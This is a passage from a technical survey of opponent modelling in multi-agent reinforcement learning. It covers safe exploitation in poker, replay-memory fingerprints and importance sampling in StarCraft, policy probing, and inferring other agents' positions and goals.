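Even an ego agent that can see all of an opponent's actions may see too few of them to model the opponent reliably. Li and Huang (2026) studied this problem in small poker games in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Their agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and departs from it only after confirming that the opponent takes some action too often or too rarely. If the opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of the equilibrium's 10%, confirming the difference requires roughly 1,000 observations of the relevant kind of situation, but an 800-hand match provides only tens.

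The test is strict because it tracks 30 frequencies throughout the match, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, and ignores deviations of less than ten percentage points. A single ordinary significance test would usually detect the same shift with about 30 observations, but an agent that kept repeating it would raise many false alarms.

Li and Huang's agent faced 12 opponents whose play differed slightly from the equilibrium in many situations. It departed from the equilibrium against only one of them in matches of 800 hands, five in matches of 2,400 and seven in matches of 5,000. In a larger version of the game, the numbers were zero, one and four. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues point out in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* that matches against people last a few hundred hands at most.

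Large mistakes are also hard to confirm when they occur in rare situations. Three other opponents made blunders that a perfect exploiter could have used to win at least 1.30 chips per hand. Li and Huang's agent gained nothing from these blunders in 800 hands because the relevant situation came up too rarely.

All of these opponents had fixed policies. If an opponent's policy drifts, old observations become misleading and the ego agent has to keep relearning its model. Suppose an opponent plays rock about half the time, and that probability rises by 0.001 per round. An average over the last n rounds has a random error of about √(0.25/n) and lags behind the true probability by about 0.001 × n/2. The combined error is smallest, typically about 0.07, with a window of about 79 rounds. If the opponent drifts ten times more slowly, the best window is about 370 rounds and the error is about 0.03.

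### Training against varied opponents

An agent that trains against a narrow set of opponents may do badly against others, so the designer needs a varied population of opponents. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained opponents one after another and gave each new one a bonus for acting differently from the average of the earlier ones, which was meant to make some of their opponent sets more diverse. Training a population takes computation before the ego agent has learned anything.

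During training, Lowe and colleagues gave each agent two or three policies and picked one at random for each episode, so that its rivals could not adapt too closely to a single style of play. In competitive games, agents trained this way did better than agents with one policy each. But every extra policy needs its own network and replay memory, and with three policies, each one plays only a third of the episodes.

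### How often the model has to be right

Suppose a safe policy earns zero, and exploiting the opponent gains g if the model is right and loses l if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, exploitation earns pg − (1 − p)l on average. This is positive only if

p > l / (g + l)

In rock-paper-scissors, paper gains an average of 0.25 per round against the rock-favouring opponent from the first section, but loses 1 per round if that opponent has switched to playing scissors every time. For paper to gain on average, the agent's model therefore has to be right more than 1/1.25 = 80% of the time. The agent gains an average of 0.125 per round if the model is right 90% of the time, and loses 0.125 if it is right 70% of the time.

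Playing paper in only half the rounds and the equal mix in the rest doesn't change the threshold, because it halves both the gain and the loss. The threshold does depend on how the model is wrong. If the opponent has switched to the equal mix, paper earns zero on average, so the mistake loses nothing.

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes several ways an opponent model can be wrong. The model may rest on a false assumption about how opponents behave, or on a small number of noisy observations. An opponent may also play cautiously at first, then become aggressive once it expects the agent to exploit its caution. It may plan this from the start, or it may notice that it has happened to look cautious and decide to take advantage of that.

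### Deception

An opponent that plans to deceive usually has to accept a loss first. Suppose it favours rock for 100 rounds to make the agent play paper, and loses 25 points on average. It then plays scissors and wins one point per round, so it needs more than 25 such rounds to make a net gain. An agent that counts all past moves equally would switch to rock after 13 of them. But an opponent that knows this rule can predict the switch and play paper to keep winning.

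Agents can learn to deceive without a designer programming them to. In one of Lowe and colleagues' games, two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target, but their adversary does not. The cooperating agents get more reward when one of them is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. Agents trained with MADDPG learned to cover both landmarks about 94% of the time, so that their positions did not reveal the target. An adversary trained without a centralised critic reached the target only 16.4% of the time. The cooperating agents lost little reward by covering both landmarks, because only one of them had to be close to the target.

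### Switching to a safe policy

An agent can protect itself by exploiting its opponent only while exploitation seems to work. *Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called GSCU. Before play, GSCU learns embeddings of opponent policies and trains one policy to respond to any of them. During play, it uses the opponent's behaviour to update its estimate of which embedding fits. It then chooses between a greedy policy, which responds to the current estimate, and a fixed conservative policy.

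An adversarial bandit algorithm makes this choice by learning from experience which policy earns more, without assuming that each policy's rewards stay the same. A simplified version picks each of the two policies with probability proportional to exp(0.2 × its total score). It picks the greedy policy 73% of the time when that policy is five points ahead, and 27% of the time when it is five points behind.

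The algorithm does not need to identify whether noise, drift or deception is making the greedy policy fail. But it reacts only after losses have reduced the greedy policy's score, so an opponent can still win some points first. Fu and colleagues prove a better regret bound for GSCU than for using either policy all the time. Their published code includes Kuhn poker tests against adaptive opponents with five different starting points. *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* also combines policy embeddings, Bayesian updates and a bandit that chooses between two policies.

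In theory, a cautious learner can still make large gains. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that, under a mild condition on the safe strategy, a learner can keep its total worst-case loss below a constant however long it plays. Its winnings from an exploitable opponent can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The condition matters because an earlier result shows that a similar guarantee is impossible when the safe strategy is a single action and the learner sees only the rewards of the actions it takes.

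### Limiting the loss in advance

Li and Huang's agent limits its possible losses before it changes strategy. It uses a restricted response, a strategy for a modified game in which the opponent follows the agent's model of it with weight p and is free to choose its own strategy with weight 1 − p. The agent plays the equilibrium when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

Restricted responses can reduce risk much more than they reduce the gain. In Leduc poker, against one opponent that called too many bets, setting p to 0.5 captured 46% of the gain from a full best response. The strategy's exploitability, the most a perfect opponent could win from it beyond the game's normal value, was only 6% of the best response's. If the same percentages applied to a gain of 0.25 and a loss of 1, the agent would gain 0.115 or lose 0.06, and its model would have to be right only 34% of the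 time to break even. This is a favourable case, because Li and Huang calculated the response from the opponent's true policy. Against an opponent closer to the equilibrium, the agent could gain almost nothing at low risk.

During a match, the agent builds a deliberately cautious model from the deviations it has confirmed, then calculates restricted responses for several values of p. It calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against each response, and uses the response only if this amount is within a preset limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's gain, but it cannot raise the expected loss above the limit, apart from a small numerical error.

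With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand towards the end of 800-hand matches against 24 opponents. An agent with perfect knowledge of the opponents would have gained 1.169. Another agent played the best response to the same kind of model half the time and the equilibrium the other half. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

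Li and Huang also tested deception, using an opponent that first showed a large weakness and then played a best response to the agent's new strategy. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

This protection takes far more computation than the networks timed earlier. Calculating one restricted response took 6.6 seconds in Leduc poker and 35 seconds in the larger version, although checking its exploitability took only a few milliseconds. The check is exact because the agent can examine the whole game, which in Leduc has only 288 distinct decision situations. A football or StarCraft agent could not do this.

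## Fingerprints: marking when training data was collected

Adding two numbers to the agent's input is another way to deal with changing policies, and it takes much less computation. These numbers, which Foerster and colleagues call a fingerprint, show how far training had progressed when the agent collected a piece of experience. The training program already has them, so no network has to infer them. A fingerprint helps an agent learn from old data while its teammates are changing, but it does not identify the agent's partner after training.

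### Why old experience misleads

A replay memory may hold experience from the start of training. Suppose an agent is foraging with a partner. A heavy item is worth 1 if the partner helps lift it and 0 otherwise. A light item is worth 0.7, and the agent can lift it alone. The partner helped 20% of the time early in training but now helps 90% of the time. The agent should go to the heavy item, which is now worth 0.9 on average. But if half of its stored attempts at the heavy item come from each period, their average reward is 0.55, so the agent goes to the light item.

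An independent Q-learner without a replay memory learns only from fresh experience, so it can gradually track the other agents' policies. Foerster and colleagues argue that this seems hopeless when a replay memory keeps supplying obsolete experience. Earlier researchers had therefore kept only recent data or switched replay off.

As with the counts in fictitious play, using less data makes estimates noisier. An agent that averages its last ten attempts at the heavy item has a typical random error of nearly 0.1, half the gap between the two items. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes the same trade-off between noisy and outdated estimates for a single-agent method that learns its policy from stored data.

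### The argument for two numbers

A deep network has far too many weights for another agent to take them all as input, but Foerster and colleagues argue that a replay memory requires much less:

1. If an independent learner's Q-function took the other agents' policies as input, as in Hyper-Q, its values would not become outdated when those policies changed.
2. To learn from a replay memory, an agent only has to distinguish the policies that produced the data in it, not every possible policy.
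3. Training produces those policies one after another, so they lie along a single path through the space of policies.
4. A marker of position on that path is therefore enough to tell them apart.

The fingerprint consists of the training iteration e and the exploration rate ε, the probability that an agent tries a random action instead of the one with the highest Q-value. An observation o becomes (o, ε, e). In the foraging example, the network can learn that the heavy item is worth 0.2 when the fingerprint is early and 0.9 when it is late. Late in training, the agent uses the current fingerprint to choose its next action, so it goes to the heavy item.

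A good marker should also change smoothly as the other agents improve. A random serial number for each episode would identify the policies just as well, but the network could not use what it learned from one episode to estimate values in the next.

The two numbers, e and ε, carry some of the same information. In the StarCraft experiments, ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 episodes, so it can be calculated from e for that period. After that, ε stayed constant and only e distinguished one episode from another. Foerster and colleagues tested the two numbers only together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

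### Reweighting old experience

Foerster and colleagues also tried importance sampling, which corrects old data by giving more weight to events that have become more likely. For each transition, the agent stores the probability that the others' policies gave to the actions they took. When it draws the transition for training, it computes the probability that their current policies give to the same actions. The loss is

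L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; θ))², where w = Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s; now) / πⱼ(aⱼ | s; then)

Here y is the usual Q-learning target, and the product runs over the other agents j. In the foraging example, an early attempt where the partner helped gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and one where it didn't gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The weighted average of the early attempts is 0.2 × 4.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0 = 0.9, which is the correct current value.

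This correction is exact on average when every agent sees the full state. Under partial observability it is only approximate, because when the other agents' policies change, so do the histories of observations and actions they are likely to have had.

The weights can also vary by orders of magnitude. Suppose each agent has five actions. A teammate that explores at random gives each action a probability of 0.2. Once ε has fallen to 0.02, its preferred action has a probability of 0.98 + 0.02/5 = 0.984, and each of the others has 0.004. The ratio of the current probability to the old one is therefore 4.92 or 0.02 for each teammate. With four teammates, the weight is the product of four such ratios and can be as high as 586 or as low as 0.00000016. All four early actions match the teammates' current preferences in only one transition in 625, but those transitions carry 94% of the total weight,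 so the agent learns mostly from a very small part of its memory.

To limit this variation, Foerster and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2, raised them to the power 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents in the team, and divided them by their running average to keep the overall learning rate constant. If they clipped the weights before taking the power, the two extreme weights became 1.19 and 0.32 before the division. This reduced the ratio between them from more than three billion to less than four, which makes training steadier but removes most of the correction.

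Importance sampling requires the other agents' action probabilities, whereas a fingerprint requires only that all agents follow the same training schedule. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that replay fixes such as those of Foerster and colleagues typically assume centralised training, but Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, discuss fingerprints as a method for agents that share nothing.

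### Tests in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in the StarCraft battles mentioned earlier, with three or five marines on each side. Learning agents controlled one side. The game's built-in AI controlled the other and always attacked, so only an agent's teammates changed their policies. Each agent saw only the part of the map around its own marine. The team earned rewards for damaging the enemy and for the health it had left at the end. To do well, the marines had to position themselves well and focus their fire on one enemy at a time.

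The researchers tested a feed-forward network, which saw only the current observation, and a recurrent network, which also kept a memory of the episode so far. They trained each kind without replay, with plain replay, and with replay plus importance sampling, fingerprints or both. The table shows the effect of each method compared with plain replay.

| Marines per side | Network | Importance sampling | Fingerprint |
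|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Feed-forward | Slight improvement | Large improvement |
| 3 | Recurrent | No improvement | No improvement |
| 5 | Feed-forward | Slight improvement | Large improvement |
| 5 | Recurrent | No improvement | Clear but smaller improvement |

Combining the two methods worked no better than using fingerprints alone. Importance sampling became less useful as ε fell, because most of the weights became tiny. Foerster and colleagues suggest that importance sampling might work better in games where agents can keep exploring.

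Plain replay beat no replay in every case, even though the stored data was outdated. Without replay, an agent that rarely explores trains almost entirely on the situations its current policy leads to. When an exploratory action takes it somewhere else, its Q-values there are out of date, and learning from them can damage the policy.

To check that the network used its fingerprint, the researchers gave it the same opening observation with different values of ε. Its estimate of future reward changed smoothly and was higher when ε was low, as it should be if teammates play better late in training, when ε is low.

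The evidence that fingerprints greatly help feed-forward networks comes from one game. In Hong and colleagues' soccer experiment with a learning teammate, described earlier, DQN with a fingerprint did only slightly better than plain DQN and much worse than DPIQN. DPIQN's different network design may explain part of that gap.

Other researchers have reused e and ε unchanged. In *Deep Learning based Wireless Resource Allocation with Application to Vehicular Networks* (2019), each agent is a radio link between two vehicles and chooses a frequency band and a transmission power. The agents all learn at once, and each agent's observation includes both numbers.

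### Recovering the training stage from play

Fingerprints helped recurrent networks less, and Foerster and colleagues suspected this was because these networks could already infer the training stage from play. The marines move at random early in training and with more purpose later. A recurrent network can tell the two apart because it retains information from earlier in the episode.

To test this, the researchers took the network's hidden state, the list of numbers that serves as its memory, from halfway through each stored episode and fitted a linear formula to predict ε from it. The predictions were reasonably accurate even for a network trained without a fingerprint. They were better for a network trained with one, which is less surprising because that network received ε as an input.

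The recurrent network may therefore have learned something about the other agents without a separate opponent model or a prediction loss. It may instead have recognised its own random moves, because its own exploration rate followed the same schedule as its teammates'. The test also doesn't show whether the Q-values depended on the information, only that it was present. With five marines a side, the fingerprint still improved the recurrent network's play, so the network had not extracted everything it needed from the episode.

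### Where the marker fails

The argument for fingerprints applies only to policies already in the replay memory, not to unfamiliar partners. After training, the agent receives the final values of e and ε as input, whoever its partner is. A feed-forward agent therefore still values heavy items at 0.9 when its partner helps with them only 20% of the time. An early fingerprint might work better with a clumsy partner, but someone would first have to identify the partner as clumsy, and the partner might not resemble the agent's teammates at any stage of training.

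A fingerprint also cannot reveal that a teammate has suddenly switched strategy, because e increases at the same rate either way. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions recent methods that adapt quickly to such switches. A recurrent policy or a learned embedding can at least respond to what the partner does.

Fingerprints cause a milder problem once the other agents' policies converge. The correct Q-values stop changing but e keeps rising, so the network has to learn that many different fingerprints correspond to the same values. Foerster and colleagues note that this makes the Q-function somewhat harder to learn and to generalise from. Something similar happens when two learners cycle through rock, paper and scissors, since the same policy keeps returning with a new iteration number. The fingerprints are still correct, but they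 make it harder to combine experience gathered against the same policy.

The method fails if two policies share a fingerprint. Suppose a designer pools data from two training runs. By iteration 2,000, partners in one run pass the agent on the left, and partners in the other pass on the right. Both sets of data carry the fingerprint (0.02, 2,000), so a feed-forward network learns values for an average of the two policies, which no partner follows. The same can happen within one run if each agent has several policies and picks one at random for each episode, as in some of the MADDPG experiments.

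Adding a label for the policy solves this during training, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar co-player, whose policy has no label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the policy version as a possible fingerprint, along with the iteration and the exploration rate. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a related safeguard in MAESTRO, a method that trains an agent against a population of past policies. MAESTRO keeps a separate list of difficult environments for each of these policies, because an environment's difficulty can depend on the co-player.

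Adding the training iteration e and exploration rate ε to the input helps little when agents learn without replay. Their data come from the latest policies, so nearly every example in a batch has the same two values.

### Sharing action probabilities

An agent without a replay memory can still benefit from knowing what its neighbours are likely to do now. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019) call this information a "fingerprint" in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*. They placed an agent at each intersection and trained the agents with A2C, which does not use a replay memory. Every five seconds, each agent chose a combination of red and green lights, based partly on the probabilities its neighbours had given to their possible actions at the previous step. Traffic changes slowly, so these probabilities are usually close to the current ones.

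On a simulated grid of 25 intersections, the agents averaged a reward of −414, compared with −845 for ordinary independent A2C agents. In a simulation of 30 intersections in Monaco, they reduced the average delay at an intersection from 60.7 to 23.5 seconds per vehicle. However, the method also included a spatial discount, which gives less weight to rewards from distant intersections and to observations from neighbouring ones, so it is unclear from these results how much of the improvement came from the fingerprints.

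Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* by tuning the spatial discount separately for agents with and without fingerprints. They also tested NeurComm, in which neighbours exchange observations and learned messages as well as action probabilities. Two of their four tasks involved traffic signals. In the other two, a line of eight vehicles had to keep a safe distance while catching up or slowing down. The table gives average rewards after training, and values closer to zero are better.

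| Task | No fingerprints | Fingerprints | NeurComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic grid | −160.2 | −155.9 | −136.1 |
| Monaco traffic | −369.7 | −359.4 | −226.3 |
| Vehicles catching up | −261.7 | −57.8 | −94.6 |
| Vehicles slowing down | −2,209 | −697.9 | −934.7 |

Fingerprints reduced the losses by less than 3% in the two traffic tasks but by 78% and 68% in the vehicle tasks. Each collision carried a large penalty, so avoiding a few crashes could explain much of the difference between the vehicle results. The small gains in traffic suggest that the spatial discount produced most of the improvement in 2019, although the two studies used different rewards and somewhat different agents.

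*EMVLight* (2022), which presents a system for controlling traffic signals while routing an emergency vehicle, also compared training with and without neighbours' probabilities. The reward converged faster and fluctuated less when they were included.

Unlike a training clock, these fingerprints are useful after training, because they change when a neighbour's behaviour changes. But the neighbours have to keep sending them, which traffic lights run by one city can do but an opponent in a competitive game has no reason to do.

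### Identifying a policy by its responses

A fingerprint can also be a record of what a policy does in a few chosen situations. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) feed a policy network a set of artificial observations called probing states and join its outputs into one vector. With four probing states and five actions, the vector has 20 numbers, however large the policy network is. A second network uses this vector to predict the reward the policy will earn. The probing states start as random noise, and training adjusts them to make the prediction more accurate.

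This kind of fingerprint could tell the two partners from iteration 2,000 apart. If a probing state shows another agent approaching head-on, one partner might go left with 95% probability and the other with 5%. The fingerprint also avoids the problem that many sets of weights describe the same policy, because networks with different weights but identical behaviour give the same responses (*Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, 2022). *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) applies the technique to Q-networks by recording their action values in each probing state.

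A policy's actions in a few probing states can reveal a lot about it. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) reproduced the behaviour of near-optimal policies for two simulated robots from their actions in a few learned states. Three states were enough for a swimmer, and five for a one-legged hopper. In another test, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using only the predictions of a second network, which saw the first network's responses to probing images. The digit network reached 82.5% accuracy with ten probing images and 87% with 50.

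These results come from single-agent tasks, and a few states that reveal how well a robot swims may not reveal how another agent would react to betrayal. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to two-agent games by training an opponent, called the detective, to approximate a best response to whatever policy it faced. For each action available in the current state, the detective simulates taking that action and then playing at random against the agent's policy. The average rewards from these simulations describe how the agent would respond from that state.

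The detective trained against stored past versions of the agent, with random noise added to their weights. The noise exposed the detective to policies the agent never had during training, which a fingerprint made of e and ε cannot describe. The agent then trained against the detective and, to further encourage cooperation, against itself. In the Coin Game, a tree-search opponent cooperated fully with the resulting agent but exploited agents trained with POLA, a successor to LOLA.

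Probing requires running the other agent's policy on chosen inputs. A designer can do this during training, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar one can only observe how the other acts in the situations that arise.

### How current methods handle old data

Many current methods avoid the problem by discarding each batch of data after brief use. PPO makes only a few passes over each batch and limits how far the policy can move during them. Jiang and colleagues report that independent PPO agents perform about as well in StarCraft as methods with centralised training, even though the algorithm doesn't correct for the other agents' learning.

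Deep Q-learning can also work without a replay memory. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduces PQN, which runs many copies of the environment in parallel. The copies provide varied data from the current policy, so the agent doesn't need old data to fill its batches. A multi-agent version adds the agents' Q-values together to estimate the value of their joint action. PQN suits fast simulators better than physical robots, because each new example takes time to collect on a robot.

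Importance sampling has proved more useful when the data are only slightly old. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) presented MA-Trace, in which many computers collect experience while a central program updates the policies. Because the data lag slightly behind the latest policies, MA-Trace weights them by the ratio of the new to the old joint action probability, usually capped at 1. With 30 computers collecting data, training without these weights was unstable and ended with poor results.

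The foraging example shows why the cap works best with short delays. If the ego agent's own policy stays the same and its partner's probability of helping has risen from 88% to 90%, the capped weights give the heavy item a value of 0.898, which is almost exactly right. If the probability has risen from 20% to 90%, they give 0.67, still below the light item's 0.7. The cap keeps the weights stable but leaves a large error when the policies have changed a lot. The type of correction also matters more with older data. *IMPALA* (2018) introduced the capped weights and, in single-agent tests, found that a simpler form of importance sampling performed about as well when the data were fresh. Adding a replay memory widened the gap between the two methods on four of five tasks.

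Stale data alone does not explain why independent Q-learning often does badly in StarCraft. In the comparison by Zawalski and colleagues, its median win rate was zero in five of 14 battles, while independent PPO's was at least 69% in every battle. But QMIX, which also uses a replay memory, reached at least 75% in 12 of the 14. Training the team's Q-functions together seems to make old data much less harmful.

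Agents can also keep old data and change how they learn from it. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a higher learning rate for updates that raise a Q-value than for updates that lower it, on the assumption that many bad outcomes come from teammates who are still learning. In the mixed memory from the foraging example, attempts at the heavy item succeed 55% of the time. With learning rates of 0.1 for increases and 0.01 for decreases, the heavy item's estimated value settles at about 0.92, so the agent correctly chooses it. But with a partner that never helps more than 20% of the time, the estimate settles at 0.71, so the agent prefers the heavy item, which is then worth only 0.2, to one worth 0.7.

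Lenient agents, the subject of *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), are also forgiving towards teammates. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that this leniency applies only at first, which reduces the risk of permanent over-optimism.

Other methods change which data the agents replay. With concurrent experience replay, all the agents train on the same time steps of the same episodes, so they learn from one another's behaviour at the same stage. DEER, from *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025), prioritises stored data according to how much the environment has changed. It improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods on four simulated robot tasks. Those tasks had only one agent, so DEER still needs testing where other learners cause the changes.

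Outdated data can even be useful. Jiang and colleagues describe BQL, a method for cooperative teams that considers several possible versions of the environment, each produced by different teammate policies, and keeps the highest value it finds. In theory, BQL needs to sample every possible version to find the team's best joint policy. In practice, it uses a single replay memory, where data from a mix of old teammate policies provides some of that variety.

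## Inferring intentions from positions

An agent that cannot see another agent's actions can often still see where it is, at least some of the time. Position-based inference uses another agent's location and movements to work out something else about it. The term covers three different problems:

- recovering an unseen action from the change of position it caused
- predicting a destination from the path so far
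- keeping a belief about where an agent is while it is out of sight

### Recovering an action from a change of position

Most next-action predictors need the other agent's true actions as training labels, but a camera records only where the agent went. An inverse dynamics model fills the gap by estimating which action led from one state to the next. By Bayes' rule,

p(a | s, s′) ∝ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

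where π is the other agent's policy and P gives the probability of the new state. As Hutter and Hansen (2022), in *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models*, explain, these two functions together determine the answer.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is. If it moves one square to the left, its action was "left". If it is directly below a wall and its position hasn't changed, it either stayed or tried to move up. If its policy is to stay 30% of the time and move up 10% of the time, the probability that it stayed is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. In a corner where the wall also blocks a move to the left, which the agent tries 10% of the time, the probability falls to 60%. The ego agent therefore needs to know something about the policy to infer the actions it would use to learn that policy.

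The set of available actions affects how much an agent's position reveals about what it did. The foraging game of Petran and Edelkamp has four moves and no "stay" action, so an agent remains in place only if its move is blocked. If it remains in place next to a single wall, it must have tried to move into that wall. In a game with a "stay" action, an observer could confuse staying with a blocked move. This is harmless if only the resulting position matters, but an agent waiting beside a door and one walking into the wall next to it will probably do different things next.

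*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) presents a learner that trains an inverse dynamics model on its own movements, for which it knows the actions. The learner then uses the model to label a demonstrator's actions and imitates them. Labels produced this way could also train an opponent model, provided the opponent moves in the same way as the ego agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that several actions may have similar outcomes, so the method needs enough examples with known actions. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), labelling errors build up in unusual situations, where a model most needs reliable data.

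### Predicting a destination from a path

Agents can infer another agent's goal from its path as well as from its actions. *GRAIL* (2026) learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations. It then scores a partly observed trajectory against every policy and picks the goal whose policy fits best.

Suppose food A is five squares to the right of an agent, and food B is three squares to the right and three up. The agent picks at random among the shortest paths to its target. There is one shortest path to A and 20 to B. Of those 20, ten start with at least one step to the right, four with at least two and one with three. If A and B are equally likely to be the target at first, the odds favour A by 2 to 1 after one step to the right, by 5 to 1 after two and by 20 to 1 after three. A step up would then rule out A.

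The ego agent was most confident just before it turned out to be wrong. The odds also depend on how the other agent chooses its path. If it always finishes its horizontal moves before going up, its first three steps give no information about its destination.

### Keeping track of a hidden agent

A path is useful only while the ego agent can see it. In *R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), two pursuers chase an evader across a map of connected locations. The pursuers know where the evader starts, but after that they see it only when it is within two steps of one of them. The evader sees everything and moves after learning where the pursuers are about to go.

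The pursuers can keep a set of the evader's possible positions. When they see the evader, the set shrinks to that one position. Otherwise, they add every location the evader could have reached in one step and remove those they can currently see. On an open grid where the evader can move in four directions or stay, the set grows from one square to 5, 13 and then 25 over three unseen steps.

A belief adds a probability to each position:

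b_new(x) = Σ_y ν(x | y) · b_old(y)

The sum runs over the positions y that the evader could have come from, and ν(x | y) is the probability that it moves from y to x. Positions outside the set have probability zero. The pursuers don't know ν, so by default they treat all the evader's moves as equally likely. After two unseen steps, this assumption gives the starting square a probability of 20% and each square two steps away in a straight line 4%. An evader running away is much more likely to be on one of the distant squares, so the belief can be badly wrong even when the set is correct.

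The belief was still more useful than the set. On a 10×10 grid, pursuers that planned with the belief caught the evader in 78% of tests, compared with 59% for those that planned with the set. The belief also did better on the other nine maps. Lu and colleagues explain that planning for the worst position in a large set made the pursuers too pessimistic, so they sometimes stayed where they were. Even pursuers that could see everything never caught the evader on the grid when they simply took the shortest path to it.

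Lu and colleagues also trained neural pursuers that used the belief, then trained an evader to beat them. Replacing the default ν with this evader's true policy raised the pursuers' success rate from 73% to 99% on the map from the board game Scotland Yard. The rate rose from 23% to 54% on a map of the Bund, a waterfront district, but only from 10% to 13% around the Hollywood Walk of Fame. An opponent model can therefore make a position belief considerably better. Updating the belief takes little computation, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of locations, but updating only every second step reduced success on the grid from 100% to 60%.

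A network can also learn from past games to estimate where a hidden piece is. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) introduces a chess variant without captures in which players score points for locating the opponent's king. On each turn, a player assigns a probability to every square and scores the probability it gave to the correct one. Agents that used a transformer's estimates scored more on average than agents that spread the probability evenly over all hidden squares. The transformer was trained on 10,000 games with the king's true positions as labels.

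Murphy shows why the true positions matter. A model trained only on what a player sees can learn to predict those observations correctly without learning where the king is when it is hidden. The learned belief became less accurate late in games against an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that this agent was moving its king where the model did not expect it.

Some agents can get training labels during play. The pursuer in *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025) decides at each step whether to request the evader's true position. Between requests, a learned module estimates the position. The module is trained on the error between its estimate and each true position the pursuer receives.

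Better information about hidden units does not always improve play. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained a network on records of human StarCraft games to predict the number and type of enemy units in each part of the map. They added it to a rule-based program that normally stores the last seen position of each unit. Using predictions for five seconds ahead to decide what to build raised the program's win rate from 61% to 66%, the same rate as using the true unit counts. Using the same predictions to position armies brought no improvement, and using the true positions reduced the win rate to 57%. The program's rules were tuned for limited vision, so it could not make good use of the extra information.

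### Relational forward models

What a teammate does next often depends on its position relative to other players and objects, such as the nearest apple. In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) built a network that represents these relationships directly as a graph. Each agent or object is a node containing its position, type and state, and agents' nodes also contain their last action. An edge runs to each agent from every other agent and every object.

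For every edge from entity j to agent i, the network computes a message, then uses the sum of the messages to update the agent's node:

mᵢⱼ = f(vᵢ, vⱼ), vᵢ′ = g(vᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ)

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the contents of the nodes, and f and g are small neural networks. The full version also keeps a summary of the whole graph. A recurrent layer carries information between steps, and the final layer predicts each agent's next action. A version without connections between entities was among the worst predictors in all three test games, so the relationships held much of the useful information.

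To use the predictions, the ego agent draws them on its map. If a teammate will move up with probability 30% and down with probability 70%, the square above it gets the value 0.3 and the square below it 0.7. The policy network receives this drawing as an extra image layer.

In one cooperative game on a 6×6 grid, two agents each earn a point whenever they occupy two marked tiles, one agent per tile. The ego agent learned alongside an already trained teammate. With a relational forward model, it needed about half as many steps of experience to reach a high score as without one. In Stag Hunt, where agents can collect apples alone or catch a more valuable stag together, the model reduced the steps needed from a million to about 600,000.

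These comparisons were fair in that both agents could see everything and had a recurrent memory, so the model supplied no information that the agent without it lacked. The ego agent also learned faster in the coin game used to test Self Other-Modeling. However, even Tacchetti and colleagues' agents without the model scored far higher than the Self Other-Modeling agents had. They suggest that the original study's baselines may have been weak, which would make its evidence for goal inference less convincing.

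Needing less experience does not mean finishing sooner. Höpner (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models*, repeated two of the experiments and timed them:

| Game | Time per update, no model | Time per update, with model | Experience needed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiles | 0.110 s | 0.328 s | About the same |
| Stag Hunt | 0.322 s | 0.627 s | About 3 million fewer steps |

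In Stag Hunt, the agent with the model needed less experience but took up to ten hours longer to reach the same reward. The simulator was very fast, so the model accounted for much of the computing time. With a slow simulator or a physical robot, needing less experience could matter more.

In the two-tile game, Höpner did not reproduce the original benefit, even when the ego agent received its teammate's true action probabilities. The agents had learned to walk to the nearest tile and switch to the other if it was taken, which requires no prediction. The teammate agents in Höpner's experiments may also have behaved differently from those in the original study. The Stag Hunt comparison used only two training runs per method.

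### Predicting destinations through fog

Petran and Edelkamp combine destination prediction with limited vision. Two agents compete for food on an 11×11 grid, and each sees only the squares within a certain radius with no wall in the way. Each food item is worth one point, which the agents split equally if they reach it at the same time.

Their opponent model predicts which square the opponent is heading for:

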